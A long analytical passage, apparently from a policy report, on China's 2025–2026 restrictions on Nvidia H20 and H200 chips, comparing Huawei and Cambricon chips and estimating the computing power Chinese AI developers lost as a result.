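Huawei's main AI chips in 2025 were the Ascend 910B and 910C. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) points out that Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for the 910B, so the available figures are third-party estimates. *NeutronSparse* (2026), a study of matrix calculations on Chinese chips, lists the 910B at 280 trillion operations a second, with a bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes a second. *MindVL* (2025), which covers model training on Ascend chips, lists the same bandwidth and 64 gigabytes of memory.

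The 910C puts two dies (pieces of silicon) in one package. *SMC-AI* (2026), a physics simulation project that ran on these chips, lists 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes a second. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) put the chip's performance at 0.76 times that of an H100, or about 750 trillion operations a second.

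Cambricon's chips are harder to compare with Nvidia's because reliable public figures for its larger data-centre chips are scarce. *Research on Intra-Chip Fusion Deployment and Optimization* (2026) describes an older, smaller card, the MLU370-S4, which uses only 75 watts. Even this card has about 65% of the H20's 8-bit speed, largely because the H20's arithmetic performance is weak.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Memory | Bandwidth | Ceiling for a 32 GB model |
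|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 125 tokens/s |
| RTX Pro 6000D | no comparable figure | 84 GB | 1.4 TB/s | 44 tokens/s |
| Ascend 910B | about 280 | 64 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 56 tokens/s |
| Ascend 910C | about 750 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 100 tokens/s |
| Cambricon MLU370-S4 | no comparable figure (192 at 8-bit) | 24 GB | not known | does not fit |

The last column is for a model with 32 billion weights, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, all of which the chip reads for every token:

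maximum tokens per second = bandwidth ÷ 32 gigabytes

For the H20, the ceiling is 4,000 ÷ 32 = 125 tokens a second. The RTX Pro 6000D's figure is the least certain. A later Tom's Hardware article gives the card 14% less bandwidth than the unrestricted RTX Pro 6000, which would raise its ceiling to about 48 tokens a second but still leave it last among the four chips that can hold the model.

Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C both outperform the RTX Pro 6000D, which the September order named. Both are also faster than the H20 at arithmetic, and the 910C is five times as fast. But companies wanted the H20 mainly for inference, where the 910C's maximum performance is 80% of the H20's and the 910B's is only 45%.

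Huawei's next-generation Ascend 950DT matches the H20's memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second and has more than three times its 8-bit arithmetic throughput, according to Epoch AI, the research group where Cottier and Bye work. Huawei scheduled it for the last quarter of 2026, about a year after the regulators reached their conclusion. The other version, the 950PR, was in mass production by early 2026, but it reads only 1.6 terabytes a second from memory. That limits it to 50 tokens a second in the example, which is lower than the 910B's limit.

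### Batching, software and links

The ceiling applies to a single request, but a commercial service handles many at once. Each user adds two operations per byte (a multiplication and an addition), so the H20 reaches its limit of 74 operations per byte at 37 users, when it is producing about 4,600 tokens a second in total. The 910C still has unused computing capacity at that point and overtakes the H20 at about 47 users.

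Real services are less favourable to the 910C than this because they perform fewer operations per byte. The chip also has to read a separate record of each user's conversation, and many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, so users share fewer of them. Liu estimated only 11 operations per byte for a large DeepSeek model, and in that case the H20 keeps its 25% lead, though the 910C is well ahead on long prompts.

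Neither chip reaches its rated bandwidth. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical paper on Huawei's large AI system, reports that the Ascend achieved 84% of its rated bandwidth, against 90% for Nvidia's H800. Liu got 81% from the H20. At these rates, the 910C in the example would produce about 84 tokens a second and the H20 about 101. The comparison is rough because the tests used different programs, but it doesn't suggest that the Ascend wastes much more of its bandwidth than the H20 does.

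Those programs were carefully tuned, but most developers start with much rougher ones. Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, has been the industry standard for years. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. The CloudMatrix384 paper describes moving existing work to CANN as "almost friction-free", but the paper is about a system that Huawei sells. One Epoch AI article describes CANN as far less mature than CUDA and hard to work with, and another calls the software for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented.

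The gap is smaller for running a popular finished model, because the chipmaker can do the work once for everybody. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, Huawei and Cambricon both supported it on the first day, according to TrendForce. Support on non-Nvidia chips had typically taken months. But work done for one Chinese chip doesn't automatically carry over to another. The *NeutronSparse* software, written for the Ascend 910B, needed separate memory management and scheduling code to run on a Cambricon chip.

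Large models also have to be split across several chips, which then spend time exchanging data. The RTX Pro 6000D is weak here too, because it lacks NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU*, it will probably rely on slower standard connections. The article gives the speed of one such connection as 64 gigabytes a second, compared with about 900 for the latest NVLink.

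Huawei is strongest at connecting many chips together. Its CloudMatrix384 system joins 384 Ascends in 16 racks, and according to the paper, bandwidth between chips in different servers is less than 3% lower than between chips in the same server. Each chip can send 400 gigabytes a second, by Epoch AI's figures. Each chip in an Nvidia Blackwell rack can send 900, but the rack joins only 72 chips. A buyer choosing between an RTX Pro 6000D and capacity on a CloudMatrix384 would have had little technical reason to pick Nvidia's card, unless the buyer's software was hard to move to Huawei's chips.

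### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 figure for Nvidia is 5.9 million chips, most of them much more powerful. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates Huawei's total computing power at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. But Huawei doesn't need to match Nvidia's worldwide output to replace the H20 in China.

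A better comparison is with the number of H20s Chinese companies were buying. Nvidia sold roughly 400,000 in the quarter to April 2025, a rate of about 1.6 million a year. The table converts Epoch AI's 2026 estimate into the number of H20s with the same total memory bandwidth.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Likely memory | Same bandwidth as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Cheaper Chinese memory, not HBM | 300,000 H20s |
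| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 344,000 H20s |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 240,000 H20s |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 H20s |
| **Total** | **1.5 million** | | **964,000 H20s** |

On this measure, Huawei's entire 2026 output equals about 60% of a year's H20 sales at the early 2025 pace. In computing power, it equals nearly four times those sales, since Epoch AI counts the Ascends as equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while a year's sales of 1.6 million H20s would equal only about 240,000. Huawei could therefore replace the H20 for reading prompts or for training, at least on paper, but not for generating text. The early 2025 pace somewhat overstates normal demand for the H20, because Chinese companies were stocking up at the time.

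The Financial Times reported that China aimed to triple its production of advanced semiconductors in 2026 to meet the demand that Nvidia had left unfilled. Epoch AI's estimates put Huawei's growth well below that, at less than double its 2025 chip output. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are 950PRs, which have only half the 910C's bandwidth. Other Chinese chipmakers may have grown faster, but Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba all compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory.

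#### Factories

Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, for the 950. US export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

Huawei has also made its dies smaller. The 910C has two of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, and engineers often estimate the share of good ones as

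yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. With an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of the larger dies would work and 45% of the smaller ones. Manufacturers can still sell some imperfect chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found many variants of the 950, with different numbers of working cores and amounts of memory. They explain that only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet the full specification, so Huawei pairs weaker ones with each other.

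#### Memory

HBM is the tighter limit in 2026. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024. Each 910C uses eight, so the stockpile is enough for about 1.25 million chips, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to produce HBM in volume. It was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

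Only 16% of Huawei's Ascend chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate use Chinese HBM. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its computing output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In August 2025, the Chinese government asked Washington to lift the restrictions on HBM as part of a trade deal, according to a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent. Yet by turning away the H20, which includes HBM, China gave up a large legal supply of the component its chipmakers needed most, even if buyers couldn't move that memory to other chips.

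#### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China, and Cottier and Bye think it uses only Huawei's Ascend chips. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips would fill the buildings. Their estimate is about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000).

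Chinese chips can evidently fill a large data centre such as Horinger. But Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, has about 14 times as much computing power, and by August 2026 Horinger had used about 11% of the 910Cs Huawei had sold. Horinger's chips have the combined memory bandwidth of about 88,000 H20s, and Nvidia sold more than four times that many H20s in the quarter to April 2025. Epoch AI's directory entry *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

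### DeepSeek's use of the Ascend 950

DeepSeek provides the best evidence that Huawei's chips can do demanding commercial work. In April 2026, the company warned that its V4 model would have limited throughput until the second half of the year, when it expected Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to arrive, according to the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek also expected to lower the price of the larger version, V4-Pro, as Huawei produced more of the chips.

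On 1 December DeepSeek published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950 and said the system was already handling substantial customer traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from a two-hour period in which requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input and half of them got a first token within 277 milliseconds. Each answer then came at about 138 tokens a second, much faster than anyone can read.

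The quick start depends heavily on caching, which means reusing the results of earlier processing when the same text comes back. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), which identifies the chip as the 950DT, reports that 97.2% of the input was already cached, leaving about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. Each chip processes 26,000 new tokens a second, so one chip would need about a tenth of a second for these, and nearly four seconds for all 98,000 tokens if none were cached. Nvidia's chips also benefit from caching, so this doesn't undermine the result, but the 277-millisecond figure would not apply to a customer who sent in a long new document.

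The generation speed can't be checked against the 32-gigabyte example, because DeepSeek runs a different model across many chips. DeepSeek also chose the two hours, and the published figures don't show how many Ascends it has or what share of its traffic they carry.

DeepSeek put its revenue at about 118 yuan ($17) per chip per hour at off-peak prices. Epoch AI assumes a 950DT costs around $20,000. At those figures, a chip's revenue would match its purchase price after about seven weeks of continuous use, before electricity and all other costs. *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026), a short item on the Chinese financial site 中财网, compares the 118 yuan with 318 yuan for an unnamed platform. The Ascend therefore earns a little over a third as much, which would be plausible given its hardware if the other platform is a current Nvidia chip.

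The results show that Chinese chips can now run a widely used model at a high standard. Training a model is more demanding, and in April 2026 the leading Chinese models still depended on American chips for it. The results also aren't evidence that the judgement of September 2025 was correct, because they come more than a year after the regulators' comparison and from a chip that Huawei had not yet released at that time.

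### The captive-market argument

The campaign could make sense even if the regulators overrated Chinese chips. A government that wants a domestic industry can reserve customers for it while its products are still worse than foreign ones. Their purchases fund the next design, their engineers find faults the maker would have missed, and the programs they write make the chip more useful to the next buyer. In time, the industry may no longer need protection.

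Without pressure, the biggest customers would probably have stayed with Nvidia. Asia News Network's *China can buy Nvidia H20 chips again* quotes analyst Ray Wang, who said in 2025 that ByteDance, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba still preferred Nvidia's products. Nvidia had reportedly ordered 300,000 more H20s from its manufacturer to meet Chinese demand. Investors expected the guidance to move customers away from Nvidia. On the day the August letters became public, Cambricon's shares rose 20%, the most the exchange allows in a day, according to the Bloomberg story republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025).

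Epoch AI describes the software part of the argument as a flywheel. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies push it to its limits and report what breaks. Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei's CANN software, and Huawei would learn early what kinds of models its future chips will need to run.

American supporters of chip exports use the same reasoning. Trump administration officials argued that H20 sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei of revenue and know-how. Brookings also argues for selling China capable but not top-level chips, to weaken the economic incentive to improve Chinese ones. If they are right, Beijing had a good reason to refuse the H20 even if it was better for inference than Chinese chips.

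#### Heim's reading

Lennart Heim thought Beijing was using uncertainty to reserve enough demand for Huawei, while companies still bought H20s for the rest of their needs. He concluded that the pressure "signals that domestic alternatives remain inadequate". If Chinese chips had been as good and as plentiful as the H20, officials could have banned it. A month later, the regulators decided nearly the opposite about Chinese chips.

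This reading doesn't fit the autumn of 2025 very well. If it were right, companies would have kept ordering H20s to cover what Huawei couldn't supply, but Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth that quarter. Officials may have pressed harder than they intended, or companies may have been more cautious than officials expected.

In 2026, Chinese officials let a few companies buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200s and steered inference towards Chinese processors. MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, reports that Beijing approved orders for about 400,000 H200s in January, but hardly any had been delivered by July. Wendy Chang, an analyst there, called Beijing's decision to allow H200 purchases "a reality check for its AI chip ambitions".

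#### If the factories already sell everything

Huawei's problem was making enough chips rather than selling them, so a captive market was of limited help. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that the company was struggling to meet demand. Qingyuan Lin, an analyst at Bernstein, told CNN that local makers were "not able to deliver the amount of chips that's needed" to replace the H20. A year later, Huawei was still short of chips and put off selling them worldwide because Chinese demand exceeded supply, according to Shilov (2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

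If companies want two million chips and Chinese factories can make only one million, the factories will sell everything they make, with or without imports. Barring the H20 would then leave Chinese developers with fewer chips without increasing domestic production, and Chinese chipmakers would earn no more unless they raised their prices.

This objection assumes that companies would buy every Ascend even if they could get all the H20s they wanted. The evidence for it comes from periods when H20s or H200s were hard to get, so it doesn't show what companies would buy if they had the choice. In 2024, when H20s were available, some companies reportedly bought Huawei chips mainly to please Beijing. Still, the shortage has been so severe that Huawei would probably have sold nearly all its chips by 2026 anyway. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) describes the shortage as far from over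 in late November.

Reserving the market could also increase supply later. SMIC and CXMT need years to expand, and they may invest more if they believe Nvidia won't return and take their customers. But US controls on chipmaking equipment restrict how they can use the money, at least for the next few years.

The more convincing reply is that barring the H20 could improve the Ascend's software, even if the number of Ascends stays the same, because it changes who uses them. The large AI developers, which would otherwise have chosen Nvidia, have the engineers best able to find CANN's faults and write better programs for it. This work doesn't need many chips, and one team's improvements can help every other Ascend user. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend support for six of its programming tools, and two months later it added the software that serves its customers.

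Shan and Patel now consider Huawei's software "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI still thinks Huawei's CANN software is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Both could be right, since DeepSeek has unusually strong engineers and close help from Huawei, which ordinary companies lack. MERICS reports that smaller firms with lighter needs are also moving to domestic chips, and *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers* (Li, 2026) describes a wider shift in spending by July.

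It is hard to say how much of this is due to Beijing's campaign. Shan and Patel say DeepSeek is in the partnership because it can't buy the computing power it needs. American export controls are a large part of the reason it can't, and they would have pushed DeepSeek towards Huawei even if the CAC had never objected to the H20. DeepSeek also hasn't committed itself to Chinese chips, as the software it released in December also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell.

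## What the campaign cost Chinese AI developers in computing power

Chinese factories could not fully replace the Nvidia chips that officials turned away. The campaign therefore left Chinese AI developers with less computing power than they would have had if Beijing had let them buy any chip that Washington was willing to license.

Losses from the campaign include only chips that Washington allowed Nvidia to sell, because US controls cause much of the overall shortage. Without those controls, Chinese companies would be buying Nvidia's newest chips, so the campaign didn't cause that loss. The H20s that companies couldn't get between April and July 2025, when the US had stopped the sales, don't count either. That June, a month before the CAC's summons, TechNode (2025) relayed a report from *The Information* that a shortage of H20s was delaying DeepSeek's next model, R2, and making it harder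 to run the existing one, R1.

Even with this definition, any estimate has to start from a guess about what companies would have ordered.

### The missing H20s

In August 2025, Kress forecast $2 billion to $5 billion in H20 sales for the quarter to late October. At $10,000 to $12,000 each, that would be about 170,000 to 500,000 chips, but Nvidia sold 4,000 to 5,000.

The missing chips equal 25,000 to 75,000 H200s in arithmetic performance, which matters more for training, and 140,000 to 420,000 in memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference. Chinese companies therefore missed out on little training capacity that quarter, but possibly a great deal of inference capacity. American paperwork caused part of the shortfall, so the campaign's share is smaller than these figures.

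Biden administration officials considered controls on the H20 but never imposed them. By one of their estimates, losing the chip entirely would make running advanced models three to six times more expensive for Chinese companies, according to a Bloomberg story republished by Advisor Perspectives. Bloomberg did not explain how the officials reached the estimate or which chip they expected companies to use instead.

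Memory bandwidth alone doesn't explain such a large increase. A company would need 2.2 of Huawei's Ascend 910Bs to match the bandwidth of one H20, or 1.25 of the newer 910Cs. Higher prices, electricity and weaker software could bring the 910B's cost up to three times the H20's, but the 910C would need a very high price or very poor software to cost that much. The estimate may fit 2024 better than late 2025, when more companies could use the 910C.

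The increase also applies only to work that companies could no longer do on H20s. They already had a lot of these chips: Nvidia sold an estimated million in 2024, according to a Bloomberg text carried by IEEE ComSoc, and roughly 400,000 more in early 2025. Suppose that all 1.4 million kept running, that another 500,000 were missing, and that companies did the missing chips' work at three to six times the cost. The average cost of all the work, compared with having every chip, would then be:

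- at three times: (1.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) ÷ 1.9 = 1.5
- at six times: (1.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 6) ÷ 1.9 = 2.3

This uses the top of Kress's range and assumes that every H20 does inference. Even so, the average bill rises by much less than the officials' figure suggests.

### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips

The best-known evidence on training comes from DeepSeek. After it released R1 in January 2025, the authorities encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips for its next model, three people told the Financial Times. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model* lists the problems as unstable performance, slow links between chips and the limitations of Huawei's CANN software. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's data centres, but DeepSeek reportedly never completed a successful training run on the chips. It went back to Nvidia chips for training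 and kept the Ascends for inference.

One of the newspaper's sources said this was a primary reason R2 missed its planned May launch. The story came out in mid-August, and Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) noted that Beijing had warned companies against the H20 only days before.

In June, *The Information* instead blamed the H20 shortage and reported that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with the model. Both accounts could be true, since a developer whose training run fails on Huawei's chips needs more of Nvidia's. But only the failed run is a cost of Chinese policy, and officials had advised using Huawei's chips months before they began the campaign against the H20. The failed run is therefore better evidence of what can happen when a company follows such advice before the chips are ready than of what the campaign cost.

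McGuire points out that DeepSeek has repeatedly called a lack of computing power its biggest constraint, including in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model. The company doesn't separate the effects of American and Chinese restrictions when it describes the shortage.

### Subsidised electricity

After the September 2025 order, several large technology companies complained to regulators that domestic chips were raising their costs, because most use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) names Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent among those facing higher bills. The Financial Times put the chips' efficiency 30% to 50% below the H20's, according to Wccftech.

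Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia responded with subsidies that cut large data centres' electricity bills by up to half. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that data centres using foreign chips don't qualify. The discount lowers the price to about 0.4 yuan (5.6 cents) per kilowatt-hour, and some provinces add cash incentives large enough to cover a data centre's operating costs for about a year, according to Tom's Hardware. Trivium China (2025) sees the subsidies as Beijing using its cheap and abundant power, one of its few advantages over the United States in AI infrastructure.

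The discount roughly offsets the extra electricity use the companies described. A chip that is 30% to 50% less efficient than an H20 needs 1.4 to 2 times as much electricity for the same work. At half price, that electricity costs 70% to 100% as much as running an H20 at full price.

Electricity is a small part of the cost, though. A 700-watt chip such as the H200 uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours in a year of constant use. Saving 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour comes to about 2,500 yuan ($350) a year, not counting cooling, while Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT. The subsidy makes domestic chips cheaper to run, but it doesn't help companies that can't get enough of them.

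### Prices and orders in late 2026

The mainland price of an eight-chip H200 server tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan, according to one unnamed person cited in a Reuters story of 6 November 2026, carried by AsiaOne. The same person said servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that the H200 figure of 6 million yuan was a quote, not a confirmed sale. At the price in a university tender that month, eight H200 cards would have cost about 3.5 million yuan. Those cards were a different version of the chip and came without a server, but the gap suggests that 6 million yuan was not the price everywhere.

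If the quoted price is roughly right, it rose while US export limits were easing. In October 2025 nobody could legally export an H200 to China, but a year later BIS had approved several hundred thousand, which should have lowered the price. Growing demand and stricter policing of smugglers pushed it up, so Beijing's limits don't explain the whole increase. But the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would fill 75,000 such servers, and sellers could hardly have kept the price at 6 million yuan if Beijing had let them all in.

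The orders for the RTX Pro 5500 also show how much demand companies could not satisfy. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that Chinese customers had ordered more than 6 million of these workstation cards, while Nvidia expected to make at most 3 million worldwide in 2027. One source said Nvidia had told partners they might get only 5% to 10% of what they asked for. Buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so the total probably exaggerates real demand. Still, companies with enough data-centre chips would have little reason to order workstation cards.

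Huawei couldn't supply the rest of the chips that Chinese developers needed. In September 2026 its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, admitted that production capacity was too tight to meet even Chinese demand, according to the Taiwanese report *中國輝達？* (SETN, 2026) and *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Huawei had just cut the planned size of its next large system from 15,488 chips to 4,096, which experts attributed to shortages of manufacturing capacity and memory.

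### How much the H200s in Hong Kong could do

The stock of H200s gives the largest estimate of the cost. Each chip performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so:

600,000 × 990 trillion = 594 quintillion operations a second

A quintillion is a million trillion. Estimates of Huawei's 2026 output, the natural comparison, differ widely. McGuire's median case is a million chips, half 910Cs and half 950s, and his high case is twice that. The Japan Times carried a Bloomberg report in autumn 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in total. The table assumes two dies per chip, with a 910C performing 750 trillion operations a second and a 950 performing 500 trillion. These assumptions are close to what Epoch AI's totals imply.

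| Estimate of Huawei's 2026 output | Chips | Quintillion operations/s | Hong Kong H200s as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's reported plan | 800,000 | about 550 | 108% |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | about 625 | 95% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | about 870 | 68% |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | about 1,250 | 48% |

In theory, the H200s in Hong Kong could therefore provide between half and all of the computing power of a year's production by China's leading AI chipmaker. They also have about three quarters of the memory bandwidth that Epoch AI estimates for that production, so they would be valuable for inference too.

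The comparison may overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C delivers 60% of an H100's performance, whereas its specifications imply about 80%. If all of Huawei's chips fell short by the same proportion, the share in Epoch AI's row would rise from 68% to 91%.

But Chinese companies might not have bought all 600,000. The American licensing records identify buyers for only 272,000 Nvidia chips, and counting only those would lower the figure in Epoch AI's row to 31%. The high mainland price suggests that Chinese companies would have bought most of the rest, provided Washington licensed them.

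#### Why delay matters

A chip in a warehouse doesn't wear out, so if Beijing admits the H200s later, their buyers will have lost only the work the chips could have done in the meantime:

lost work = number of chips × speed × time spent waiting

Nearly all of the stock seems to have reached Hong Kong between mid-July and early November. If it arrived at a steady rate, the average chip had waited about 12 weeks by early December. For 600,000 chips, that is roughly 138,000 chip-years, or as much work as 60,000 H200s could do in a little over two years. Sixty thousand is the top of the range for deliveries to the large internet companies by November. Data centres would have needed time to install the chips, so the true loss is smaller.

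Chips that arrive late are also less useful for training leading models. According to McGuire, the computing power used in a leading training run grows 4.2-fold a year. A cluster that could handle such a run today would have about half the necessary power in six months and about a quarter in a year. It would still be useful for smaller models and for inference.

The loss becomes permanent if the chips go to other countries. That could happen now that Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed H200s to China, and part of the loss would then be due to Nvidia's decision, whatever its reason.

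### Ways round the shortage

The H20s companies stockpiled in early 2025 reduced the impact at first, but they helped less each month because the market was growing so fast.

#### Renting abroad

Many Chinese developers train their models on computers rented from cloud providers outside China. This was legal under US rules for most of the campaign, and Beijing's import controls don't apply to a chip that stays in Malaysia. A company with a large overseas cluster could lose its H20 order and still train its next model on much better hardware. While developers could still rent abroad, they probably lost less computing power to the campaign than the chip counts suggest.

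It began to close at the start of November 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was requiring cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. According to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), the rule covered only new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff passed it on verbally. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report.

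On 19 November a much stricter US rule took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical exports. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

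Providers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises that firm's research. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that the rule has already delayed or cancelled. Some sellers have gone further than the law. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that they now refuse to supply a provider that will rent any of the capacity to Chinese companies. Thousands of Nvidia's B300s, many originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers, are up for resale, and B300 rental prices have fallen about 7% in a month.

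Washington caused the loss of this rented capacity, so it doesn't count among the campaign's losses. But it makes Beijing's restrictions hurt developers more, because a developer that can no longer rent B300s in Malaysia has more use for an H200 in China. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may move their training to the mainland and run finished models overseas. They would then need many more training chips inside China, and Beijing is keeping hundreds of thousands of suitable ones in Hong Kong.

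#### Smuggling

The Financial Times' 2025 estimate of $1 billion in smuggled chips over three months may cover only a small part of the trade. SemiAnalysis says its data shows that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. The 600,000 H200s would draw about 0.42 gigawatts. That counts only the chips, while SemiAnalysis may be counting whole servers or data centres. If its figure is roughly right, smuggled chips could provide as much computing power as the entire Hong Kong stock.

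Smuggled chips may have reached leading developers too. An unnamed senior US official said DeepSeek trained its V4 model in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, despite the export controls. But smuggled chips are expensive, and buyers can't count on Nvidia to repair them.

### Do Chinese models show the loss?

The best Chinese open-weight models (ones that anyone can download), such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, are only months behind the leading American models. A severe shortage of computing power should have produced a larger gap.

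This is decent evidence against the most alarming estimates of lost computing power, but it is little help in judging the smaller ones. Nobody knows how far behind these models would be if their developers had received the H200s. Moonshot and its rivals may also have trained on rented or smuggled chips, which the campaign did not take away. Test scores show how well a developer trained its model, while the H20 was mainly useful for serving customers. A company can release an excellent model and then have to limit how many people use it, as DeepSeek did with V4.

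The H20's weakness at training is a better reason to think the campaign did little harm to Chinese models in 2025. DeepSeek reportedly trained R1 on a cluster of 30,000 H20s, 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The H20s made up 60% of the chips but only about 18% of the cluster's computing power, assuming the H800 is an H100 with slower links between chips.

H20s were still useful for training, because teaching a model to reason involves generating huge numbers of practice answers, and generating text is what the H20 does best. Losing them could therefore slow this stage of training and service to customers. The argument doesn't apply to the H200. Even the analysts quoted by Feng described Beijing's partial opening in July 2026 as easing a training bottleneck.

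Scarcity may also have pushed Chinese developers to write more efficient software. When they can't buy more hardware, they have good reason to reuse earlier results, shrink their models' memory needs and program Chinese chips carefully. Some of this work will remain valuable after the shortage ends, which offsets part of the loss. But American developers also try to save computing power, and they have more of it for testing ideas. Greater efficiency also doesn't reduce the loss from each missing chip, because if better software lets every chip serve twice as many customers, a chip stuck in Hong Kong could have served twice as many too.

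### Who pays

The large platforms received the letters and lost the most chips, but they also have the most ways to cope, so for them the campaign mostly means higher bills and slower growth. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had H20s from before the campaign and were among the first companies Beijing considered for H200s. They can order millions of weaker cards, and when their electricity bills rose, local governments paid part of the increase.

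Start-ups have fewer options. Many rent their chips from the same large platforms, which also need them for their own models and can raise prices when chips run short. Import approval does little for a company that can't afford a large order, and the end of overseas rental will do the most harm to start-ups without their own data centres. DeepSeek is an exception because officials care about its success. It was on the list for H200s and gets close help from Huawei, though official attention also led to its failed training run on Ascend chips.

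Universities have the least money and buy in the smallest quantities. Northwestern Polytechnical University's October tender for two H200 cards listed a little-known local supplier and a total price of 874,700 yuan (about $130,000), or roughly 437,000 yuan per card. A year earlier, a dealer's price for a whole server came to 250,000 yuan per chip. The university is on a US trade blacklist, which partly explains what it pays. But a laboratory that needs two cards can't negotiate with the NDRC the way Alibaba can, and it has to pay whatever price the shortage has produced.

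## Was Beijing bargaining with Washington?

Beijing may have accepted the loss of computing power because it hoped that refusing the chips would get it a better deal from Washington. But Chinese officials may also have feared the chips, wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, or been angry at how an American cabinet member described the H20. No record of their deliberations is public, so the best available test is to compare what Beijing did with what each motive would have led it to do.

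### Four possible motives

If Beijing was bargaining, its reasoning was roughly that refusing the H20 would make Washington's concession worthless and let Beijing press for stronger Nvidia chips, or for looser limits on HBM, the memory that Chinese chipmakers badly need. Washington had presented the H20's return as a concession in July 2025, and in August it claimed 15% of the revenue. If Chinese companies had rushed to buy the chip, Washington could have asked for something in return and would have had little reason to offer anything stronger.

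Refusing a chip makes sense for Beijing when

(p × B) + D + S > H

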